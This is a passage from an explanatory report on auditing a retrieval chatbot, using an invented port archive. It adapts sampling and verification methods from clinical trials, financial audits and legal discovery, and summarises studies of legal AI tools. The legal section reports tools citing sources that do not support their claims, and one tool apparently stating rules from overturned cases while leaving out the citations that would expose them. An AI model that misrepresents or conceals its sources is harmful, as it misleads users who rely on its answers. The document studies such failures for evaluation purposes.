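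Re-abstraction can't catch an error that both readers make. If each gets 3 percent of fields wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one field in 1,100. But people tend to misread the same things. Two archivists looking at a faint 7 in an inspection report could both read it as a 1, and the program would list no difference.

### How often people get it wrong

Error rates vary widely between studies and are often higher than in the newborn study. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled research published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 6.57 percent for abstraction from medical records, with a margin of error from 5.51 to 7.72 percent. It was 0.29 percent when one person typed data into a computer and 0.14 percent when two people typed the same data independently. A chatbot's task is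 much more like abstraction, which requires finding the right entry in a long chart and interpreting it, than like typing, which requires copying what is on a form.

The pooled figure combines error rates ranging from 0.7 to almost 28 percent. Garza and colleagues note that differences in how researchers count errors and fields can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The review also relied on one person to abstract the error rates from the papers. When that person reread a tenth of the papers at least a year later, the reliability for those rates was 86 percent.

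Journal articles resemble a chatbot's answers even more closely, because their authors attach sources to sentences. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in medical writing against their sources. A quotation here is any claim an author attributes to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

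Overall, 16.9 percent of the quotations were wrong. Major errors, which usually mean the author seriously misrepresented the source, appeared in 8.0 percent of quotations. One author claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. Another 7.8 percent had minor errors. For example, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

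Many researchers also count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding from an earlier paper, which happened in 5.3 percent of quotations. The port's chatbot would make the equivalent error if it cited a later summary of pier closures instead of the 1987 inspection report. The user would find the claim in the summary but couldn't tell whether it reported the inspection correctly.

These rates are also uncertain, because results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. Checking a quotation also takes judgement, and in the seven studies that measured agreement between checkers, the average kappa was 0.73.

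The counting method makes a large difference here as well. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported a total error rate of 25.4 percent. Jergas and Baethge later recalculated the rate to allow for authors who cite the same source several times, and it dropped to 17.0 percent. The drop came from the change in method, since the 2025 review found no improvement over the whole period it covered, which began in the 1980s.

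### Auditing the port's chatbot in the same way

The port could treat its chatbot as the first reader of the records and a trained person as the second. Before the audit, its staff would list the kinds of claim that are critical, including load limits, because a wrong one could hurt somebody, as well as dates, names and the reasons for a closure. The auditor would check every critical claim in the sampled answers against an image of the original page, but only some of the other claims.

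For at least some of the questions, a second reader would see the question and the records but not the chatbot's answer or the auditor's labels. She would search the collection herself and write down the critical facts an answer should contain. The port could also use her list to score the answer's completeness. The second reader shouldn't be one of the retired inspectors who comment on answers, for the same reason that a trial monitor shouldn't treat the trial's patients.

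The auditor would then log every difference between the chatbot's answer and the second reader's notes. The auditor and second reader would settle each difference together by checking the original page. Four invented entries show what the log might contain.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Second reader's notes | Original records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did Pier 4 reopen? | 1989 | 1990 | A notice gives 1 May 1990 | Chatbot's error |
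| What condition were its inner piles in? | Corroded | Probably corroded | "Probably the same, could not reach them" | Chatbot's error |
| What was the load limit on Pier 2 in 1992? | Ten tonnes | No limit | An inspector set the limit in 1991, and another lifted it in 1993 | Second reader's error |
| Why did Pier 4 close? | Corroded piles | The pier was unsafe | The report describes corroded piles and orders the closure | No error |

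The log should keep all four entries, even though the chatbot was wrong in only two. Without the others, nobody could tell how reliable the second reader was. Her mistake about Pier 2 is also useful because the port's users could easily make it too.

### Where the comparison with trials fails

A field in a trial database usually has one right value, but a question about history may have several good answers. For example, the records support both "corroded piles" and "the pier was unsafe" as answers to the question about Pier 4.

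Trials have a similar difficulty with outcomes that require judgement. Under the ICH guideline, a sponsor can appoint a committee to decide whether such outcomes meet written criteria, and its members typically don't know which treatment a patient received. Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest that such a committee could be more efficient than source data verification for tumour response. The port could ask two archivists to decide only whether the records support each disputed answer, without telling them which release produced it.

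A trial form also has a fixed number of fields, while a chatbot's answer can contain any number of claims. Padding an answer with easy, accurate claims lowers its error rate, just as counting blank fields in the newborn study lowered the rate from 3.0 to 1.2 percent. The port can guard against this by reporting the completeness score alongside the error rate.

Corrections also last longer in a trial. Once hospital staff correct a date of death, it stays corrected unless somebody changes it again. A chatbot writes a new answer every time, so developers can fix its answer about Pier 4 and still get the old error when a user words the question differently.

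### Using human error rates as a benchmark

Error rates for form fields are hard to compare with error rates for chatbot claims, because a field may hold only a date while a claim may express a cause. A 3 percent rate of unsupported claims in the port chatbot's answers would therefore be weak evidence that it is more accurate than the abstractors in the pooled research or about as accurate as the trained readers in the newborn study. The abstraction figures also come from papers at least 18 years old. Extracting data from journal articles is closer to reading an archive, and *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimate that when one person does this, about 30 percent of the results differ at least slightly from the reference.

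Trained people who know they will be checked still make mistakes, so it is hard to insist that a chatbot be perfect. But this doesn't show that the same error rate is acceptable in a chatbot, because a chatbot can repeat its mistake to everyone who asks the question, while a researcher's misquotation appears in one article.

The port's own archivists would be a fairer benchmark. They could answer 50 of the audit questions from the records, with citations, and graders could mark their answers and the chatbot's by the same rules. The graders might guess from the style which answers came from a person, but the questions and records would be the same. The archivists should have a realistic time limit, since someone who can spend a day on each question will make fewer mistakes than someone with people waiting.

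## Sampling and direction of testing in financial audits

A company's accounts, like a chatbot's answers, are statements compiled from a large number of documents. Auditors can't read all the documents in either case, so financial auditors have rules about where a check should start and how much it should cover.

### Vouching and tracing

An auditor can test accounts in two directions. In vouching, she picks an entry, such as a sale of £4,000, and looks for the invoice and delivery note behind it. If the sale never happened, the paperwork will be missing or won't match. In tracing, she starts with a delivery note from the warehouse and looks for the sale in the accounts. As AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* explains, vouching tests whether recorded transactions occurred, and tracing tests whether the accounts omit any transactions.

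Vouching can't find omissions, however many entries the auditor checks, because a missing sale has no entry to pick. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, requires an auditor who is looking for omissions to sample from a source that contains the omitted items. To find unrecorded debts, for example, she can take payments the company made after the end of the year and check whether the year-end accounts listed the debts.

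The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has its auditors record the direction of each test on a form, with one line for where the test starts and another for where it leads. In an example from GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), an auditor finds a later payment of $10,000 that the accounts should have listed as a debt but didn't, and records the item as 100 percent misstated.

Most of the chatbot checks described so far, including the FActScore and RAGAS scores and citation precision, only vouch. They would give a perfect score to the port's outdated answer about the load limit on Pier 2.

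Recall at *k* comes closer to tracing because it starts from passages marked as relevant. But the people who build a test set may choose passages that make good questions, and an unscanned page can't lower the score. Measuring completeness is also a form of tracing, but it covers only records that bear on a question somebody thought to ask.

### Starting from the shelves

For a real tracing test, the port would start with its paper records. An archivist would draw 100 of the 40,000 at random, using the register of boxes and folders, not the search index. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the international sampling standard, requires auditors to obtain evidence that the list they sample from is complete. The search index would be incomplete if the scanning team had missed a box.

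The archivist reads each record and writes down the main fact a reader would learn from it. She then writes a question a user might ask, which the fact should help answer. The question shouldn't give the fact away, and it should use today's words, since copying the record's phrasing would make the search too easy. She does all this before anyone asks the chatbot anything. A colleague then asks it each question once and marks whether the fact appears in the answer.

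Here are four invented results.

| Record drawn | Question | Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1993 note that lifts the load limit on Pier 2 | Was there a weight limit on Pier 2 in 1995? | Yes, ten tonnes | Fact missing, because the search returned only the 1991 note |
| A 1958 letter about an injured crane driver | Did anyone get hurt working the cranes in the 1950s? | The records mention no injuries | Fact missing, because nobody had scanned the box |
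| A 1974 survey of berth depths | How deep was Berth 2 in 1974? | The depth in the survey | Fact present |
| A blank timesheet | None possible | None | The archivist draws another record |

A checker vouching the answer about injuries would start from the answer, search the same index, find nothing to contradict it, and probably pass it. The archivist finds the letter only by starting from the box.

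The standards also let an auditor who draws a properly cancelled cheque replace it with another item, and the archivist can do the same with the blank timesheet. But if the supporting document for an item is lost and no other check can replace it, the auditor has to count the item as a failure. The port should likewise count a record as a failure when it is on the register but missing from its folder. Otherwise the worst-kept parts of the archive would drop out of the test.

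Suppose the chatbot leaves out the fact for 17 of the 100 records. The port then knows that users who ask directly about its records won't get the fact for roughly a sixth of them. The share of incomplete answers in daily use may be different, because users ask about some records every day and about most of them never. Some of the 17 questions may also have been badly worded. Trying a second wording helps to find the cause, but the score should keep the first result.

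### Fifty-nine answers

The port can use attribute sampling to decide how many answers to check. Auditors use this method when each item either passes or fails, and they first define a failure. At the port, an answer could fail if it contains an unsupported claim about a critical matter or omits a fact that would change the answer. The sampling unit is a whole answer because claims within one answer tend to fail together, which is also the reason for resampling by question.

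The auditor then chooses a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate she could accept. The PCAOB suggests 5 percent or less when she wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, and 10 percent or more when she has other evidence. Finally, she chooses a confidence level. At 95 percent confidence, a chatbot whose true failure rate equals the tolerable rate should have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing the test.

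The sample size follows from these choices. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is exactly 5 percent. A randomly chosen answer is then sound with a probability of 0.95, and the chance that *n* answers are all sound is 0.95ⁿ. The auditor needs this chance to be at most 0.05:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The auditor needs to check 59 answers. If she finds no failures among them, the result supports a failure rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a chatbot with a failure rate of 5 percent or higher would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing 59 sound answers in a row.

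GAO's table lists 58 for the same settings, which gives 94.9 percent confidence, so the difference is presumably due to rounding. The size of the population hardly matters unless it is very small. A sample of 59 answers is as informative about a chatbot that has answered four million questions as about one that has answered 40,000.

If the auditor wants to allow one failure, she has to add the chance of exactly one failure, which could occur at any of *n* places:

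0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

With 92 answers the left side is 0.0521, which is slightly too high, but with 93 it falls to 0.04998, which is low enough. Allowing one failure therefore raises the required sample from 59 answers to 93, and allowing a second would raise it to 124.

The larger sample is less likely to reject a good chatbot. If the true failure rate is only 1 percent, a test that allows no failures in 59 answers would reject the chatbot about 45 percent of the time, while a test that allows one failure in 93 would reject it about 24 percent of the time. Wrongly accepting bad accounts is a more serious mistake than wrongly rejecting sound ones, which PCAOB treats as a matter of efficiency because the extra work that follows would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion.

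The auditor has to choose the sample size and the number of failures she will allow before she starts. If she checks 59 answers, finds one failure and then extends the sample to 93, the chatbot gets two chances to pass. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 5 percent would then pass about 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5. GAO tells its auditors not to evaluate an extended sample with the ordinary tables, and generally to consult a sampling specialist before selecting more items. Developers who keep drawing fresh questions until a release passes make the same mistake and give it even more chances.

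The PCAOB gives an example of a sample of 60 items with a tolerable failure rate of 5 percent. No failures is acceptable and two or more is not, but the example doesn't cover a single failure. For a sample of 60, McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 4.9 percent with no failures and 7.7 percent with one. One failure is therefore also unacceptable, because 7.7 percent is above the tolerable rate.

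A chatbot can also pass the test and still give many faulty answers. If the port's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a year, a failure rate just under 5 percent means nearly 500 faulty answers. To support a rate below 1 percent, the auditor would need to test 299 answers and find no failures.

The arithmetic also assumes that the checker notices every fault. If she catches only half of them, 59 apparently clean answers support a claim that the fault rate is below 10 percent, rather than below 5 percent. Auditors call this nonsampling risk, and checking every item wouldn't remove it. Planting errors is the best way to estimate its size.

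When an auditor finds a failure, the developers may well say it was a fluke. The FRC allows financial auditors to treat an error as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't affect the rest of the population. Often there are other errors with the same cause. If the chatbot gave a wrong date because the scanning software misread a carbon copy, the auditor can check the other carbon copies.

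### Giving more weight to harmful errors

A plain random sample gives a wrong load limit the same weight as a wrong tugboat name, even though the load limit error is more serious. Financial auditors have the same problem with large and small invoices, and they deal with it in two ways.

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the items into groups and samples each group separately, so she can put more effort into the groups where errors would matter most. Suppose the port sorts last year's questions into three groups and checks 200 answers. The last column gives the upper limits from McGraw Hill's table, at 95 percent confidence for each group.

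| Subject of the question | Share of all questions | Answers checked | Failures | Failure rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load limits and water depths | 5% | 100 | 8 | 8% | 14.0% |
| Closures and repairs | 35% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 18.8% |
| Everything else | 60% | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 11.4% |

Simply dividing 15 failures by 200 answers gives 7.5 percent, which is wrong because the port checked far more load-limit questions than users ask. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to its share of all questions:

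0.05 × 8% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.60 × 2.5% = 5.4%

The port should also publish the separate rates, because a skipper who asks about water depth has little use for an average drawn mostly from answers about other things. The third group has the lowest failure rate, but its margin of error is wide because it has only 40 answers, and its result can't support a conclusion about the other groups.

The other way is value-weighted selection. The auditor draws individual pounds at random from the total and examines the invoice each pound belongs to, so an invoice for £10,000 is 100 times as likely to be chosen as one for £100. A chatbot's answers have no monetary value, but the port could give each question points for the harm a wrong answer might do.

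Suppose a list of 1,000 questions has the same mix as the table. Each of the 50 questions about loads and depths gets 50 points, each of the 350 about closures and repairs gets 5, and each of the other 600 gets 1, for a total of 4,850 points. If the auditor draws 59 points at even intervals, starting from a random one, about 30 will fall on questions about loads and depths. A plain random sample of 59 questions would include about three.

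If none of the 59 answers fails, the result supports the conclusion that faulty answers carry less than 5 percent of the points, but not that they make up less than 5 percent of all answers. Unlike amounts in pounds, the points are a matter of opinion, so somebody other than the developers should set them before the audit. It also makes sense to check how much the selection would change if a load limit were worth 20 points instead of 50.

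Value weighting makes tracing more important because an invoice missing from the ledger adds no pounds to the total, so the auditor can never draw it. Similarly, a danger that appears in the port's records but in none of the listed questions has no points, so sampling by points can never select it.

### Testing a control and testing results

Auditors distinguish between tests of controls and substantive tests, which check results. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. An auditor can test this control by looking for the manager's approval on a sample of payments, or do a substantive test by checking whether the payments themselves are right.

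The port might have a rule that an archivist must open the record and sign a form before the developers act on an expert's comment. The auditor tests this control by drawing 60 comments and looking for the signed form for each. She tests the results by checking the chatbot's answers against the records.

The two tests can give different results. A comment with no form may still be accurate, just as a payment without an approval may be proper. The PCAOB therefore expects control failures to be more common than the errors they lead to. I think the opposite case, a signed form for an inaccurate comment, is a bigger worry in an archive than in accounting, because a busy archivist may have signed the form without opening the record.

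 The auditor can find out by repeating the check herself on some of the signed comments, which auditors call reperformance.

Auditors can test fewer results when a control works. For 95 percent overall assurance, GAO's auditors generally require at least 63 percent assurance from testing the results if the risk of error is low, 86 percent if it is moderate, and 95 percent if it is high. With a tolerable error rate of 5 percent and no errors allowed in the sample, those levels would mean checking 20, 39 or 59 chatbot answers.

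The port should be slow to reduce its testing on the basis of sound controls. Its rule covers experts' comments, but a retrained search model could start to favour outdated records even if no one has commented. Checking all 59 is safer until the port has seen, over several releases, that the answers are sound when the controls are.

One sample can serve both purposes if the auditor draws answers that changed after a comment, then looks for the form and checks the answer for each one. The PCAOB requires this sample to be as large as the larger of the two samples the auditor would otherwise have drawn, and requires the auditor to evaluate each kind of failure separately.

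### Experts who grade their own tuning

American law bars a firm from keeping the books of a listed company that it audits. Even an honest bookkeeper who misunderstood a contract when she recorded it will probably misunderstand it again when she checks the entry, and she also has a reason to hope that the entry is right.

Experts who tune a chatbot and then grade it are in the bookkeeper's position. The retired inspector who wrote that Pier 4 closed "mainly because of budget cuts" will recognise that answer as true when he sees it in the audit. Suppose he grades 60 answers and passes all of them, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 4.9 percent. An archivist from another port then grades the same 60 against the records and finds six that repeat the inspectors' comments without support in the records, which raises the upper limit to 18.8 percent. The sample and the arithmetic were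 sound both times, but they can't correct for a grader who checks answers against his own memory.

The audit still needs people who understand piles and cranes, and accounting has rules for relying on such specialists. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor may rely on a specialist whom the company employs or hires, but she must assess whether the company could influence the specialist's judgement. The more the company could influence it, the more persuasive her other evidence must be. She must also evaluate the specialist's data, assumptions and methods.

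At the port, the inspector could still explain technical terms and mark the supporting lines in the records, but someone who has never commented on the chatbot would decide the label. This takes time, and an outsider will sometimes reject a reading that any inspector would accept, so the inspector should be able to appeal to a second outsider.

A small archive may not be able to pay outside graders, but it could exchange graders with another archive. Having each inspector grade only the subjects he never commented on is cheaper but less reliable, because the three inspectors may share the same beliefs about every subject. Financial auditors aren't perfectly independent either, since the companies they audit usually pay their fees.

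### Changing answers and an endless list of questions

Unlike an invoice, which stays the same between readings, a chatbot may answer the same question differently an hour later. An auditor who wants only the overall rate can still ask each of 59 randomly chosen questions once, because the result covers the average over both questions and runs.

The overall failure rate is a poor guide to how often the chatbot fails on any particular question. If it gets the load limit on Pier 2 wrong one time in ten, asking once will miss the problem 90 percent of the time. For the few questions where an error could hurt somebody, the port can ask each one 59 times. If every answer to a question is correct, the failure rate for that question, in that wording, is probably below 5 percent.

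The lack of a complete list is a harder problem. A ledger has a fixed number of entries, so the auditor can number them and draw a random sample, but nobody can list every question that people might ask a chatbot.

The port's log of past questions is the nearest substitute. The auditor should sample from all the entries, including repeats, because a wrong answer to a popular question misleads more people. But the log covers only a certain period, and a newspaper story about a collapsing pier could change what people ask overnight. The log also contains few questions from people who gave up on the chatbot after one bad answer. Tracing starts from the register of records because the register is complete, but it doesn't show what people want to know. Lawyers who need to find what a search missed on a particular question sample the documents that the search did not retrieve.

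Questions that experts pick because they look difficult are good for finding faults. The PCAOB lets auditors select risky items this way, but auditors can't project the results to the rest of the accounts. If the chatbot fails 10 of 50 hard questions, that doesn't mean it fails 20 percent of the time. Nor does a clean result on 50 of the experts' favourite questions show that its failure rate is below 6 percent. If the port draws 59 questions from its March log and finds no faulty answers, it can claim a failure rate below 5 percent only for the questions people asked in March and the release that answered them.

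## Looking for missed documents and false citations in legal work

In an American lawsuit between companies, each side can demand the other's relevant documents during a stage called discovery. A large company may have to search millions of emails, so its lawyers often use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which they label some documents as relevant or irrelevant and a program learns from the labels to rank the rest. When the lawyers stop reading, the other side will want to know how many relevant documents they missed. An auditor likewise needs to know what a chatbot missed when it answers that no record mentions something.

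### Precision, recall and elusion

Three fractions describe a search:

precision = relevant documents returned / all documents returned

recall = relevant documents returned / all relevant documents in the collection

elusion = relevant documents left behind / all documents left behind

Reviewers can calculate precision by reading the documents that the search returned. Recall is harder to calculate because, like recall at *k*, it depends on relevant documents that nobody has seen. The elusion test estimates how many there are from a random sample of the documents that the search did not return.

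Suppose a user asks the invented port's chatbot what the port did when inspectors found corroded piles, and the chatbot answers, "In every case, the port closed the pier." To check this, an archivist searches all 40,000 records for corrosion, rust and the older terms she knows. She reads all 1,000 records the search returns and finds that 300 describe corroded piles, so the search's precision is 30 percent. She then draws 1,500 records at random from the other 39,000 and finds three more that describe corroded piles.

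elusion ≈ 3 / 1,500 = 0.2%

missed records ≈ 0.2% × 39,000 = 78

recall ≈ 300 / (300 + 78) ≈ 79%

The search missed about a fifth of the relevant records, even though its elusion rate was only 0.2 percent. If only 378 of the 40,000 records are relevant, even a search that returned nothing would have an elusion rate below 1 percent. The port should therefore convert elusion into recall before it reports anything.

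### Why rare documents make the estimate unstable

The estimate of 78 missed records is based on only three finds. The 95 percent interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.04 to 0.58 percent, or between 16 and 228 missed records. That puts recall between 57 and 95 percent, a range too wide to tell whether the search was excellent or poor. If the archivist read four times as many records and found 12, the recall interval would still run from about 69 to 88 percent.

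A single doubtful label can also change the estimated recall. It rises to 85 percent if she decides that one of the three records describes stained piles rather than corroded ones, and falls to 74 percent if she finds a fourth relevant record.

Small samples tend to make a search look better than it is. If 78 relevant records really are missing, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 82 percent of the time, and in those cases the estimated recall will be 100 percent. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to take a smaller sample. Reporting the confidence interval removes most of this advantage, because a small sample gives a wide interval.

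Lawyers have sometimes chosen a sample size without asking what they could learn from it. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field, because a sample of that size estimates elusion with a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. But 2 percent of the port's 39,000 remaining records is 780, more than twice as many as the search found. The true margin is much narrower when relevant records are rare, so the sample is more useful than the 2-point margin implies, but lawyers still can't tell from that margin how precise the recall estimate will be. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) suggests stating the size of the random sample instead of a margin of error and confidence level.

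*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) offers another way to estimate what a search missed. It adapts a method that estimates a population's size from how often repeated samples include the same members. If new rounds mostly find documents that earlier rounds already found, few are probably left. The method worked well in simulations. At the port, though, every round could miss a handwritten page that the scanning software garbled, which would make the estimate too low.

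### A protocol from an antitrust case

*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), an order by a magistrate judge in Illinois, required a fuller version of the test. It divides a party's documents into those its reviewers marked relevant, those they marked irrelevant, and those the software excluded before anyone read them. The party draws 500 documents at random from each of the first two groups and 2,000 from the third. A lawyer who knows the case then labels all 3,000, mixed together, without seeing which group each came from or how anyone labelled it before.

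The party then scales up the count of relevant documents in each sample to estimate the number in the whole group. Recall is the estimate for the first group divided by the sum of all three estimates.

The second group matters because people miss relevant records too. The port's archivist read 1,000 records and rejected 700. If a colleague rereads 350 of those and finds 20 that do describe corroded piles, that implies about 40 among the 700. Recall for the search and the reading together then falls to 300 / (300 + 40 + 78), or 72 percent. A better search wouldn't recover those 40 records, because the search had already returned them.

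Under Gilbert's order, a recall of 70 to 80 percent is consistent with an adequate review, but neither that figure nor a lower one settles whether the review was adequate. The parties also have to consider what the missed documents contain, since missing 50 copies of a known newsletter matters less than missing one new memo. At the port, one missed report of a pier that stayed open despite corroded piles would refute the chatbot's answer, even if recall were 95 percent.

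The order lets a lawyer from the original review label the sample, as long as the labelling is blind. The other side receives a table of the labels and copies of the relevant documents the review had missed, apart from confidential legal communications. The order doesn't entitle the other side to see the documents the lawyer marked as irrelevant, so it can't easily challenge a labeller who is too strict about what counts as relevant. The port has no opposing party to withhold documents from, so it could have a second reader label the whole sample.

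Lawyers also disagree about which steps need testing. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* objects to vendors and commentators who want to validate only the software and exempt keyword filters and manual review. Gilbert's protocol covers manual review, and it requires a sample of 2,500 rejected documents when a party uses no software. However, it treats the documents left after any keyword filtering as the complete collection. If a filter removed relevant documents before the review, the recall estimate won't include them. The port should therefore draw its sample from the register of boxes, as in tracing.

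### Claims about the whole collection

An elusion test is useful for checking claims about the whole collection, such as "no record shows", "in every case", "the only pier" or "three closures in the 1980s". A citation can't establish such a claim unless the cited record itself makes the same statement about the collection. Most chatbot answers don't need the test, because one good record is enough to support a claim like "Pier 4 closed on 12 March 1987".

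Suppose the log shows that the model had received 15 relevant records when it wrote "in every case". That is about 4 percent of the estimated 378, so the answer went far beyond what the model had read. The archivist should then check the 303 relevant records she has found for a counterexample, since one is enough to mark the claim as contradicted. If she finds none, the claim is still unproven, because about 75 relevant records probably remain unread. The chatbot could then fairly say that the port closed the pier in all 303 cases found, but not that it did so in every case.

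Sampling is much worse at testing a claim that "no record shows" something. If exactly one of the 39,000 remaining records mentions an injured crane driver, a random sample of 1,500 has less than a 4 percent chance of including it. The archivist would do better to search again with different words, ask a colleague where such a record would be, and read the most likely boxes in full. If a random sample after that contains no such record, it can support the claim that such records are rare, but it can't show that there are none.

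Reading 1,500 records takes 25 hours even at one minute per record, so the port could do this for only a few important answers. For the rest, the developers could have the chatbot answer "the search found no record of an injury", which a checker can confirm from the log. Some users will still take that to mean that nobody got hurt, so the answer should also mention any boxes the port hasn't scanned.

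### Three checks on a citation

Before relying on a citation, lawyers check whether the authority (usually a court decision, statute or rule) exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether it is still good law, meaning nothing later has overturned it. The first check gets the most publicity because chatbots have invented court cases. But *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a claim it doesn't support.

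The legal examples in this table come from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) and *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025). The port's examples are invented.

| Check | Legal example | Port example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | The chatbot cites a 1987 report number that the port never issued |
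| Does it support the statement? | A research tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court decided | The chatbot cites the 1987 inspection report for "mainly budget cuts" |
| Is it still in force? | A research tool presented a rule as valid and cited the case that overturned it | The chatbot cites the 1991 note for the load limit on Pier 2, which an inspector lifted in 1993 |

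Citation precision covers the first two checks but not the third. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should also consider dates, jurisdiction and the status of the source. For the port, the third check depends on the date the user is asking about.

Legal databases mark decisions that later courts have overturned, as an archive can mark superseded records, but checking the cited source's mark isn't always enough. In a trial question before their main test, Magesh and colleagues found a tool citing a valid case, with a favourable mark, for an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The cited case had only described the older decision that set the standard. The port would have the same problem if a 1992 letter to a shipping company repeated the ten-tonne limit, because nobody would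 have had reason to mark the letter as superseded.

Hiding overturned sources can make matters worse, because the reader gets an outdated rule without the citation that would have exposed it. Magesh and colleagues saw another tool repeatedly state rules from overturned cases without citing the cases. They suspect that it wrote the statement first, then added citations and left out any case with a warning mark. If the port filters superseded records, it should do so before the model writes its answer.

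### The Stanford test of 2024 products

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested three commercial research tools between March and May 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three used RAG, and the companies had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations or providing "hallucination-free" citations.

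The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't favour questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a place or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. People graded every answer. A fourth person, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.77).

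An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or answered correctly without citing a source for the key points. Only correct answers with sound citations counted as accurate.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
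| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered without a legal database. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look equally safe in the last column, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, about 21 percent of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with roughly 45 percent for each of the other two. An auditor should always report how often a chatbot declines to answer alongside its error rate.

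Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. Length probably explains only part of the gap in hallucination rates, since Westlaw's answers were 60 percent longer but contained hallucinations almost twice as often.

The causes also differed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 percent of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. In one reasoning error, Westlaw's tool produced the false claim that a court had recognised users' rights to digital content they created in a game. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant, much as the Taiwanese gazette only described councillors' requests.

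These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers chose difficult questions to test whether RAG had solved the problem, as the vendors claimed. They also counted partly complete answers as correct, so the study provides little evidence about omissions.

### Vendors' replies and later evidence

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. It tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, and Thomson Reuters objected that the product wasn't meant for researching case law, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. The objection was fair because the tool searched only the company's own practical guides. Thomson Reuters then provided access to the Westlaw product, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

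According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate. But the company hasn't published results that outsiders could check. LexisNexis promoted the first version of the study as a win over its rival, under the headline *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. It also released a new version of its tool after the researchers had finished testing the old one.

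Both companies have since released newer products, so the 2024 rates are weak evidence about what lawyers use today. The best-known later comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), did not test either company's products. It compared lawyers' answers to 200 research questions with those of ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). All four tools scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A press release from Alexi reports 80 percent accuracy for its own tool and 71 percent for the lawyers.

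LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are missing from those results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its scores private. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published ones will probably look better than the market as a whole. The Vals scores also can't show whether tools have improved since the Stanford test, because the products, questions and scoring were all different. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that such studies are few and that each covers particular tools at one point in time.

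Court cases show that the newer products can still fail, but not how often. In April 2026, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer in *U.S. v. Farris* over a brief his staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases, but some quotations were false and some arguments misleading. The court blamed the lawyer for not checking them. The number of court cases worldwide involving AI errors fell in the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026). The fall could reflect better tools, more careful lawyers or errors that are harder to notice.

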